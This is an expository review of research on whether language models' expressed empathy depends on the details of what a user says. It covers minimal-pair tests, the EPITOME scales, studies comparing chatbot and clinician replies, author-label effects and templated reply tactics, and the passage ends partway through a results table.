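# Does a language model's expressed empathy track the specifics of what the user said?

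## What it would mean for expressed empathy to track what a user said

Expressed empathy is the concern for another person, and the understanding of their situation, that someone conveys in words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce a great deal of it. Nearly a quarter of American adults have turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, reports that raters often judge AI replies more empathic than replies written by people. These ratings don't show how much of the warmth depends on the particular message, since a model might send the same kind words to anyone who sounds sad. A reply *tracks* the message if the concern it expresses changes appropriately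 when a relevant detail of the message changes.

### One message, several replies

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote twelve messages to test one of the company's models. Each message was meant to suggest an emotion without naming it. In the message for sadness, a user says their dog died that morning after fourteen years together and adds, "I don't know what to do with all his things."

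Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their pet of fourteen years has just died, and it replies, "I'm so sorry for your loss. Grief can be overwhelming, and there is no wrong way to feel. Be gentle with yourself, and lean on the people who love you." This reply would suit a widow equally well. Now suppose it replies, "Fourteen years, and he was still here yesterday. You don't have to decide anything about his things today. If the bed and the bowl are hard to walk past, put them in a cupboard for now, and keep the collar where you can find it." It would be absurd to send this reply to a widow, because it refers to the pet's bed, bowl and collar.

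The second reply depends on the message in three ways. It repeats details the user gave, the fourteen years and the dog's things, which is *mention*. Its concern also fits, in kind and strength, what those details mean for the user, who lost a daily companion hours ago. This is *appraisal*. It also helps with the user's difficulty, a house full of the dog's belongings, by saying the user need not decide what to do with them today. This is *adjustment*, which means that what a reply offers, asks or leaves unsaid depends on those details.

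Mention can occur without the other two. Suppose the first reply began with "I'm so sorry that you lost your dog this morning after fourteen years, and that his things are still all around you," and was otherwise unchanged. It would contain every fact in the message, but its concern and advice would still be the ones for the widow. A model can produce such a sentence just by copying details from the message. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists this move among ten "tactics" of supportive writing and calls it paraphrasing, which it defines as restating what the other person said to demonstrate understanding.

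A response can also appraise a person's situation while mentioning very little of what they said. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a counselling exchange with a heart patient whose latest test results were good but who is still scared by a certain pain. The counsellor answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The patient had not said this just before, so the counsellor had to work out what the pain meant.

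Lahnala and colleagues point to a psychological theory in which people appraise a situation by how pleasant it is, how much effort it will take, how much control they have, who is responsible, how surprising it is and how certain the outcome is. An observer empathises to the extent that their appraisals match the person's. On this view, the emotion alone, "sad", is a poor summary of the dog message. If the user had decided that morning to have the dog put down, they might feel responsible for the death, and guilty as well as sad. If a car had hit the dog, the death might have come as a surprise. A model that detected sadness and answered in a sad tone would treat all these users alike. Lahnala and colleagues criticise most computational work on empathy for aiming at little more than that.

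### Changing one detail

The second reply alone can't show that the model is tracking what the user said, however apt it looks. The model might tell everyone who mentions belongings that nothing needs deciding today. Sending another message, identical except that the dog died last spring, would test this. Two messages that differ in one detail form a *minimal pair*. Someone who has lived with a dead dog's things for months probably doesn't need to hear that today is too soon, and might welcome a question about why they are thinking about it now. If the model still reassures them that nothing needs deciding today, it is giving a stock response.

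Comparing one reply to each message is not enough, because a model chooses its words partly at random and can answer even the same message differently on a second try. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore draws *k* replies to the original message and *k* to the altered one, then scores how similar pairs of replies are in meaning. The scores for pairs of replies to the original message form *P*₀, which shows how much the replies vary when the message stays the same. The scores for pairs with one reply to each message form *P*₁. If the altered detail has no effect, *P*₀ and *P*₁ should be similar.

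To test whether the gap between the two sets of replies is larger than chance would explain, Rauba and colleagues shuffle all 2*k* replies into two random piles and recompute the gap, repeating this *B* times. If *c* of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). For example, if none of 99 shuffles produces a gap that large, the p-value is 0.01. The test can detect only differences that the similarity score picks up, so it will miss a real change in concern if the score barely distinguishes brisk from tender versions of the same advice.

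Any edit changes the wording along with the fact. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Merely rewording a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is little evidence of sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed a set of medical triage cases, with 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of these, the edit had a larger effect than the model's own variation over repeated samples, but 12 of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. The dog message therefore needs a third version that states the same facts in other words, with about as much rewording as the edit involves, since heavier rewording had a larger effect on the answers.

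It is uncertain how well this carries over to consolation. Yang and colleagues worked mostly with questions that have a fixed set of answers, and their most sensitive measures need the probabilities of those answers, which open-ended replies don't provide. They also concede that a paraphrase can shift the meaning, which makes the test too strict. This seems likely to happen often when users describe distress, because the choice between "died" and "passed away" may itself carry meaning.

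Even if the difference survives all this, it shows only that the model is sensitive to the detail. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not assess whether a model *ought* to respond to it. A chatbot that scolded the user for keeping a dead dog's bowl since last spring would be responding to the date, but nobody would call it empathic. Other details, such as whether the dog was a spaniel or a terrier, should make no difference. This is why tracking also requires that the change be fitting.

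Part of the answer is to predict how a change in the message should change the reply. Yang and colleagues did this for job biographies, predicting that a swap to female terms would shift a model away from "professor" and towards "nurse". The swap shifted the log-odds that way by about half a unit but rarely changed the final answer. For the dog message, the prediction might be less reassurance about today and more questions about the months since. But the same reply can suit one person and irritate another. *EMPA* (2026), a scheme for evaluating emotional support, includes a test that keeps the conversation and reply the same and changes only the recipient's needs, for instance to those of someone who dislikes analysis and abstract jargon. The reply's score should then change. Outsiders can make reasonable guesses about what fits, though Lahnala and colleagues consider a person's own account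 of their thoughts and feelings more accurate than a third party's reading.

### A form with blanks

Most of the model replies Gueorguieva and colleagues examined follow one template, a typical sequence of tactics, but replies that share a template can still track what each user said. A model could paraphrase, validate and advise in that order every time and still say different things to the owner of the old dog and the owner of a puppy.

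A model that follows a fixed sequence of steps could adapt each step to what the user said, or it could insert only a name and a date into stock text. The sequence is the same in both cases, so counting the steps can't distinguish them. A fixed sequence does limit how well a reply can adapt, because some users need a step left out. For example, a user who only wants to talk about their dog is badly served by advice, whatever it says.

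### Understanding, sharing and feeling

Psychologists usually divide empathy into at least two parts. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels, and affective (or emotional) empathy is having an emotional response to that person's state. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) adds a motivational part, which is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to recognise emotions well, but argue that it has no affective or motivational empathy at all. In their view, a system that doesn't share joy or sorrow is being untruthful when it writes as if it did, and it gives up nothing when it expresses care.

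Whether a lack of feelings rules out empathy depends on the definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) explains that in health care, the word has come to mean understanding a patient's emotional experience and communicating that understanding, without sharing the feeling. A lack of feelings is a much weaker objection to this kind of empathy.

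The tracking question can be asked under either definition, because it concerns how replies depend on messages. Even in people, feeling and tracking don't always occur together. A friend may weep over the dog but, having misheard, console the user about the wrong one, while a tired vet may feel almost nothing and still say exactly what the owner needed. Whether a model's replies track what the user said would therefore not show whether the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what it writes, but they likewise stress that these patterns do not imply any subjective experience.

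Rubin and colleagues come close to a claim about tracking when they write that a chatbot would react with "comparable enthusiasm to anyone else". This could mean that two strangers who send the same message get the same quality of attention, which is surely right and compatible with perfect tracking. Another reading is that the reply would be much the same whatever the message contained, an empirical claim that experiments with minimal pairs could refute.

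### The EPITOME scales

Much of the research scores replies with EPITOME. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced this scheme for online peer support. It has three scales, each scored 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below come from that paper, and all reply to a person who is about to have an anxiety attack.

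| Scale | What it covers | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern on the supporter's part | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | An understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Interest in what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

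Eight trained annotators applied the scales to 10,143 pairs of posts and responses, with fairly good agreement (an average kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect). Separate scales are an improvement on a single rating. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single rating reveals little about *how* a reply is empathic.

But the scales were not designed to measure tracking. "I feel really sad for you" gets the top score and would suit almost anyone in trouble. "This must be terrifying" is specific about the feeling, but would fit a cancer scare as well as an anxiety attack. The explorations scale comes closest to measuring tracking, since Sharma and colleagues reserve its top score for specific questions that name the experience to explore. Advice on its own scores 0 on every scale. The tip about the bed and the bowl, which contains most of the second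 reply's adjustment to the dog's owner, would therefore probably score nothing, while the all-purpose "I'm so sorry for your loss" would score on emotional reactions.

### How a model writes a reply

Some of the evidence comes from inside the models, so it helps to know roughly how they write. A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds something to it, including information from earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces a single token through this process. The model uses the final list for the latest token to compute how likely each possible next token is. It picks one, partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so both the user's message and the reply so far affect every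 new token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's internal activity, or activations. According to a common hypothesis, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, a concept such as fear or warmth corresponds to a *direction* in this activity, which is a pattern across the numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Ha and colleagues looked for such directions by averaging the activity at the end of 100 replies that scored at least 1 on an EPITOME scale and subtracting the average for 100 replies that scored 0. Once researchers have a direction, they can use a *probe* to measure how strongly it is present at a given point in the text. They can also add it to the activity while the model writes and see how the reply changes, which is called *steering*.

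## Studies in which raters compare chatbots with clinicians

The belief that chatbots are more empathic than doctors rests mostly on one kind of experiment. Researchers take a patient's written question, often from a public forum, and the reply a clinician gave at the time. They then put the same question to a chatbot. Raters who don't know which reply came from which source score each one for empathy, usually from 1 to 5. In nearly all of this work they are *proxy raters*, who judge the replies in place of the person who asked for help.

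### Ayers and the Reddit doctors

Later studies followed the design of *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly selected 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers' medical questions. In December 2022, they entered each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three licensed health professionals judged each pair of replies, for a total of 585 evaluations.

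The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the evaluations. The chatbot's replies had an average empathy score of 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the physicians' replies. The chatbot scored 4 ("empathetic") or higher on 45.1% of its replies, and the physicians did so on 4.6% of theirs.

One of the patients had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician's reply began "Sounds like you will be fine," then recommended flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye," explained at length how to rinse it, and addressed the fear of blindness only in its last sentence. The raters gave ChatGPT 4.67 for empathy and the physician 2.33. ChatGPT's opening only mentioned the accident, repeating it back to the patient, and its rinsing instructions would suit anyone with bleach in their eye.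 The physician's first sentence was curt, but it addressed the patient's fear.

The comparison was closer for another patient, who asked whether a cough that had lasted three or four weeks might be damaging their lungs. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and hand washing. Its reply scored 3.00 for empathy against the physician's 2.67, but only one of the three raters preferred it overall.

### Pooling the comparisons

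Many similar studies followed. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 comparisons in a search up to November 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians.

These studies used different scales, so the review divides each difference in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Across the 13 studies with usable data, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher than clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues put the gap at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

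The advantage varied widely between studies. It was 2.08 standard deviations over patient relations officers answering complaints, but only 0.15 over neurologists. The comparison with neurologists was the only one to use a validated empathy questionnaire; the other 14 mostly relied on a single question the researchers had made up. Ayers and colleagues' study, which made the finding famous, is not typical, because its result of 1.91 was the second largest in the set.

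Both exceptions came from dermatology. In one, clinicians used more empathic language than Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. In the other, dermatologists scored 0.99 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5. The second study is one of only two in the review where clinicians answered their own patients and had access to their records, which the usual study design doesn't allow. In the other, which used messages to an internal medicine practice, GPT-4 scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the clinicians, about half the pooled difference. Two studies are limited evidence, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, but these results are what one would expect if knowing the patient helps clinicians write replies that suit that patient.

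Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and found a difference of 1.02 standard deviations in AI's favour when they pooled four of them. This is weak independent confirmation because the earlier review had already included six of the ten studies. One of the newly included studies compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found practically no difference in empathy (3.98 against 3.95). ChatGPT did worse than the doctors when the material came from back-and-forth consultations between patient and doctor.

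That last result matters for tracking because patients can reveal what is really bothering them during a consultation. In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on the review, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) object that blinded ratings of written answers miss this side of care. They argue that empathy in practice is also "timing, calibration, and response to evolving patient cues."

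### Newer models and live conversations

The reviews mostly cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to 50 questions from r/AskDocs with the most popular physician reply to each. Four medical practitioners scored every reply on ten qualities, including "Empathetic" and "Context Aware". "Context Aware" covers whether the reply uses the person's circumstances, avoids assumptions about them and asks for essential missing information.

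This second quality is close to adjustment, as the term is used here, and both models did well on it. Raters agreed that the models' replies were context aware in more than 90% of ratings, and they rated the physicians' replies negatively significantly more often. GPT-5 exceeded 90% for context awareness but not for empathy, so the raters evidently distinguished between the two. This is probably the best evidence from the comparisons with clinicians that chatbot replies fit the person. But each rater saw only what the model wrote to one person, so a reply could seem to fit well without the rater being able to tell which details, if any, had shaped it. Failure to ask for clarification was also among the most common complaints in the raters' comments on this set of replies.

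In two other recent comparisons, chatbots working alone did not get the highest ratings. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (2025), 129 people rated discharge texts from emergency eye care without knowing the source. They gave GPT-5 3.97 for empathy and the clinician 4.30. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), which used simulated end-of-life cases in intensive care, explanations that a chatbot drafted and doctors revised were rated higher than those written by either alone.

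Evidence from live conversation is scarcer. The closest case in Howcroft and colleagues' review is a trial at a hospital reception, where software transcribed what patients said, a system built on GPT-3.5 answered under human supervision, and patients heard the answer as speech. Raters who were not the patients scored transcripts, and they rated the system above the reception nurses on empathy. *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (2026) tested a ChatGPT-based doctor in four simulated consultations, and patients and clinicians agreed in 20 of 24 ratings that it was an empathetic communicator. The sample is tiny and doesn't show how a human doctor would have done. Neither of the two reviews contains a study in which patients talk to both a model and a clinician and then rate them.

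### Therapists and crisis responders

Trained crisis responders may be a fairer comparison than doctors on a forum, because comforting people is part of their job. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and compared responses to them. Participants rated the AI's responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. They also rated them as more "responsive", which covers understanding and validation as well as care, and this partly explained the higher compassion scores. Readers therefore felt that the AI had understood, but these ratings don't establish whether it would have shown a different understanding to someone in a slightly different situation.

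*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) asked 43 licensed mental health clinicians to compare AI and expert answers to letters in a newspaper advice column. The clinicians rated the AI higher on emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and motivational empathy (3.66 against 3.27). Cognitive empathy, or understanding the other person, is the measure closest to tracking the specifics of what someone said. The AI's lead on it was not statistically significant (3.67 against 3.39), though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

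Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found nearly the opposite pattern when comparing relationship advice from GPT-4 with advice from ordinary people. GPT-4 scored clearly higher on cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56), somewhat higher on motivational empathy, and no higher on emotional empathy. The two studies differ in their human writers and their raters, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to any general claim about which component of empathy chatbots are good at.

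Festor and colleagues could have learned more from their material about whether expressed empathy tracks the specifics of a situation. The writers had advised a friend facing a break-up, and their instructions varied three details: whether the relationship had lasted 3 months or 20 years, whether the couple was heterosexual or homosexual, and whether the trouble was cheating or a move abroad. The researchers could have tested whether GPT-4's advice for a 20-year relationship would have seemed just as empathic to someone leaving a 3-month one. The main analysis of the first experiment instead compares human texts with AI texts, and one authorship label with another.

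### Separating the writing from the label

When readers know or guess that a machine wrote a reply, their score may reflect what they think of machines. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the two influences. They took 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions at random, with both original replies, and varied who had really written the reply and who participants believed had written it. Each of the 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, and rated the reply as if they were the patient. The analysis included only people who could summarise the question accurately and remembered who the author was supposed to be. These were the average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5:

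| | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Ratings differed by about one point depending on the actual author and by about 0.3 depending on the stated author. The two factors did not interact, so the physician label raised ratings of the chatbot's replies about as much as it raised ratings of the physicians' own. Ruben and colleagues also report partial eta squared, the share of variation that one factor accounts for after setting the other aside, which was 0.60 for the actual author and 0.17 for the stated author. These shares are probably inflated, because the analysis appears to average the ratings for each question first, which removes much of the disagreement between individual readers.

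Eleven research assistants were asked to code the replies for 13 features, each from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), so that the chatbot's writing could be compared with the clinicians'. They didn't know who had written the replies or what the study was about. In the table below, *d* is the difference in standard deviations, and it is positive when the chatbot's replies had more of the feature.

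| Feature | Chatbot | Physician | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized/active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
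| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seeming hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The first row shows that the chatbot's replies were much more personalised than the physicians', but not that they depended more on what the patient said. Ruben and colleagues' example of active listening is a sentence that begins "You mentioned that this has been going on for several months", which is mention, not appraisal or adjustment. The methods also say that the assistants read the replies, but don't mention the patients' questions. Someone who reads only the reply can see that it refers to the patient's cold feet, but not whether the patient was worried about them.

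The study also left out replies that asked for further information, because they implied a longer conversation. Only 12 of the original 195 exchanges had such a reply, so this hardly affects the averages. But asking about what is unclear is one of the main ways a reply can depend on a particular message.

### The patient who was 28

One exchange that Ruben and colleagues print in full shows how much a personalisation score can leave out. The patient is 28 and has high blood pressure, and a cardiologist is checking for coarctation of the aorta, a narrowing of the body's main artery. The patient has read that people not treated for it as infants live to 35 on average, and is "actually freaking out."

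ChatGPT's reply expresses sympathy, calls the anxiety understandable, and names the suspected condition along with the patient's high blood pressure, cold feet and numb legs. It explains what coarctation is and says the outlook depends on many factors, but doesn't mention the figure of 35. It recommends a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist, which the patient is already getting, and suggests a mental health professional for the anxiety.

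The physician also begins by saying sorry, then explains that the number is an average for people who never get treatment, and tells the patient "YOU are not a statistic." The physician works out from the patient's account that the dangerous complications have most likely not developed, and promises that the patient will not suddenly drop dead. In the terms used earlier, ChatGPT's reply has plenty of mention, but the physician's has more appraisal because it identifies what the detail means to the patient and responds to that.

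One exchange can't show that physicians generally track specifics better, especially since this physician's reply is several times longer than the forum average. But it does show that a reply can repeat a patient's symptoms, validate their feelings and recommend follow-up without addressing the one thing that frightened them.

### What the coded features explain

Ruben and colleagues then tested how well the features predict empathy ratings, using principal components analysis to group features that tend to rise and fall together. In the physicians' replies, the features formed three groups, which together explained 62% of the variance in empathy ratings. In the chatbot's replies, they formed four groups, which explained only 22%. For both the physicians and the chatbot, a "relationship-oriented" group that includes validation, reassurance and active listening predicted higher ratings.

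The 22% may be low partly because the chatbot's replies were alike in some ways, which left less variation to explain. They varied about half as much as the physicians' replies in how hurried they seemed. But they varied more in validation, and their empathy ratings were about as spread out. Some of the unexplained variance must be noise, since only about 22 participants rated each question's replies across all four conditions. The rest could come from accuracy, how well the replies fitted the patient, or anything else that the assistants didn't code. Neither percentage measures how far a reply depends on the patient's question, because nothing about the question went into either calculation.

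### What people think of the author

BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes further experiments on labelling, by the psychologist Anat Perry and colleagues, in which AI wrote every response. Participants who believed that a human had written the response found it more empathic and supportive. According to Harvard D3, a research institute that summarised the same work, the label mattered when the response emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them, but made almost no difference when it emphasised understanding.

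Festor and colleagues also told some participants that their texts came from humans and others that they came from AI, but in their first experiment the label had no significant effect on any of the three kinds of empathy. *AI-Generated Empathy* nevertheless treats the penalty for an AI label as one of the field's main findings.

The label experiments are useful for studying tracking because they change only the reply's stated author. If two people read the same reply to the same message, the reply tracks the message equally well for both. If one of them scores it higher because of the label, the score partly measures beliefs about the author. The results from Perry's group suggest that this may affect questions about understanding less than questions about caring, so questions about understanding might be the better ones to ask.

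In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether each response came from a human or an AI, and always told them the true source. In four studies, participants showed a modest preference for humans, choosing them between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's responses higher when they chose them, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

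The size of the AI's advantage depended heavily on who the human writers were. In the first two studies, the writers were undergraduate research assistants, and the AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, which used responses from crisis responders and other people whose writing had previously scored well, the AI's lead in empathy shrank to 0.18 points.

The fourth study comes closest to ordinary use. Participants described six situations from their own lives, and some hours later rated responses that a stranger or GPT-4o had written for them. They were in the best position to notice a stock reply because they knew exactly what they had said and meant. They still rated the AI's responses 0.26 points higher and felt more "heard". This is better evidence than a proxy's rating that the responses fit what the participants said, but the gap is small, and the strangers,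 who were recruited online, may well have written something generic too.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that most people crave empathy from those who know them individually, and that they may accept a clumsier response from a close friend for that reason. None of the comparisons with strangers can test this.

### Length, hurry and effort

The chatbot and clinician replies in these studies differ in much more than how closely they attend to the patient. In Ayers and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When they looked only at physician replies of above-median length, the preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. In a study of breast reconstruction questions included in Howcroft and colleagues'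 review, researchers asked ChatGPT for brief answers, and these did not score significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' replies.

A longer reply has more room for the patient's circumstances, but also for stock sympathy and general advice. An overall rating doesn't show which of these the reader liked.

The largest difference that Ruben and colleagues' assistants found between chatbots and clinicians was in how hurried they seemed, and it was larger than the difference in active listening. Seeming unhurried may raise empathy ratings by giving an impression of effort. Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that the AI had put more effort into its responses than the humans had. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a 0.80-point rise in rated empathy. A long, tidy, unhurried reply looks as if someone took trouble over the reader, but a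 chatbot can produce one for every patient in seconds.

The physicians on r/AskDocs were unpaid volunteers writing to strangers. Ruben and colleagues warn that such replies are probably not a fair sample of how doctors write to their own patients. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used questions from autistic patients on a paid Chinese consultation service. GPT-4 still scored higher for empathy, but by 0.51 points, compared with 1.50 in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The two studies also differed in language, raters and model, so payment is only one possible reason for the smaller gap.

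Blinding can also fail. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians on real questions about drug treatment. Three evaluators tried to identify the chatbot's replies and were right 209 times out of 210. The physicians did better in that study. If raters in other studies could tell the sources apart as easily, their scores may include some of the bias that blinding is meant to remove.

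### Why a high rating is not enough

Even if raters scored replies of equal length from equally careful writers, a high empathy score would not show that a reply depended on the details of the message. In a study by He and colleagues, three senior physicians scored relevance separately from empathy. They rated 36% of GPT-4's replies below "relevant", compared with 25% of the physician-written replies, but gave GPT-4 higher marks for empathy. They preferred the physician-written replies overall. So the same experts can find replies more empathetic but less relevant.

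Patients may find it even harder to judge whether a reply is right for the case. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), raters compared GPT-4 with specialists on 100 questions from a German website. Richter and colleagues report that physicians considered a few of GPT-4's answers potentially harmful, and that patients rated even those highly.

In the standard study, readers rate each answer alongside the question it was written for, and researchers report the average rating. A single stock answer that pleased every reader would score very well on this measure. To find out whether the rating depends on how well the answer fits the question, researchers would also need readers to rate swapped answers, where one patient's question is followed by the answer to another patient with a similar complaint. If the swapped answers scored nearly as well, the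 high average would owe little to the details of what each patient said. Neither Ayers and colleagues nor Ruben and colleagues collected such ratings.

Even swapping answers would test only what readers notice. Testing the model requires a minimal pair, two messages that differ in one detail. For example, the patient with the suspected heart defect could be 58 instead of 28, and so have outlived the frightening average of 35 by more than two decades. A reply that tracked the message would be different for this patient. ChatGPT's reply mentions age only as one of several general factors in the outlook. It doesn't address the patient's being 28 or the figure of 35, and would suit either patient equally well.

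## What the wording of models' empathic replies shows

Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled the supportive moves in 3,265 replies by models and 1,290 by people. They found that most of the models' replies follow one template, which is much less common in people's replies. Readers in their first study still rated the models' replies as more empathic, as readers usually do, but ratings measure how readers react to a reply rather than what it contains. Replies that follow a template could still track the specifics of what the user said, so it matters which moves the template contains and what the models write for each one.

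### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues drew up an initial list of tactics from the psychological literature on empathy and social support, and three raters revised it as they read replies. The final list has ten tactics, seven of which appear in the template, each represented by a letter.

| Tactic | Letter in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
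| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | "that was out of your control" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Questioning | none | "How are you feeling?" |
| Assistance | none | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
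| Self-disclosure | none | "I've had that happen to me before too" |

The raters marked the exact phrase that carried each tactic and gave no phrase more than one label, so they often split a sentence in two. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed," "It's understandable that" is validation and the rest is paraphrasing. When the same tactic came several times in a row, such as three pieces of advice, they counted it once.

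As a check, all three raters labelled the same 100 replies. They agreed well on individual sentences (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whole sequences. Turning one rater's sequence into another's took an average of 3.68 changes, in sequences only about 10.6 tactics long.

### From a reply to a string of letters

One example is the stock reply to the owner of the dead dog: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Grief can be overwhelming, and there is no wrong way to feel. Be gentle with yourself, and lean on the people who love you." The first sentence is an emotional expression (X). The two validating statements in the second count as one (V), and the two pieces of advice in the third also count as one (A), so the reply is coded as the string XVA.

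Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their template with regular expressions, which are formulas that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Their shortest version, Pattern 1, is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. It works through the string from left to right:

| Part | What it requires | What it matches in XVA |
|---|---|---|
| `^` | The match starts at the beginning of the reply | |
| `X?` | One emotional expression, or none | X |
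| `[PV]+` | One or more paraphrases or validations, in any order | V |
| `[XE]?` | One emotional expression or empowering statement, or none | nothing |
| `[AIP]+` | One or more pieces of advice, information or paraphrasing, in any order | A |

Pattern 1 matches the whole reply. It also matches the other reply to the same owner, about the bed, the bowl and the collar. That reply restates what the owner said (P), reassures them that nothing needs deciding today (V) and gives advice about the dog's things (A), so its string is PVA. Pattern 1 therefore doesn't distinguish the stock reply from the one written for this owner, because the letters mark only what kind of move each phrase makes, not whether its content fits the person.

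The longer patterns add more stretches, alternating between `[VXER]+` and `[AIP]+`. Pattern 5, the longest, is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`. A reply like XVA is too short to match it, so the results for Pattern 5 also include replies that a shorter pattern matches from beginning to end.

Each pattern gets two scores. Coverage *across* replies is the share of replies that match the pattern. Coverage *within* replies is the average share of a matching reply's letters that the pattern covers, so a pattern that matches the first four letters of a ten-letter string covers 40% of it. Short patterns tend to score high on the first measure and long patterns on the second. Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for patterns that scored high on both, partly with a search algorithm and partly by eye.

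### Two studies

The patterns come from the first study, which used 101 posts by people seeking support on Reddit. Three models each answered every post, and 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote a total of 290 replies. Patterns chosen to fit one set of replies may fit others less well, so a second study tested them on replies to 1,000 posts, using newer models from the same three families. The human replies in that study were the top-voted comment of at least 100 words under each post.

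| Writer | Pattern 1, across | Pattern 5, across | Pattern 5, within |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
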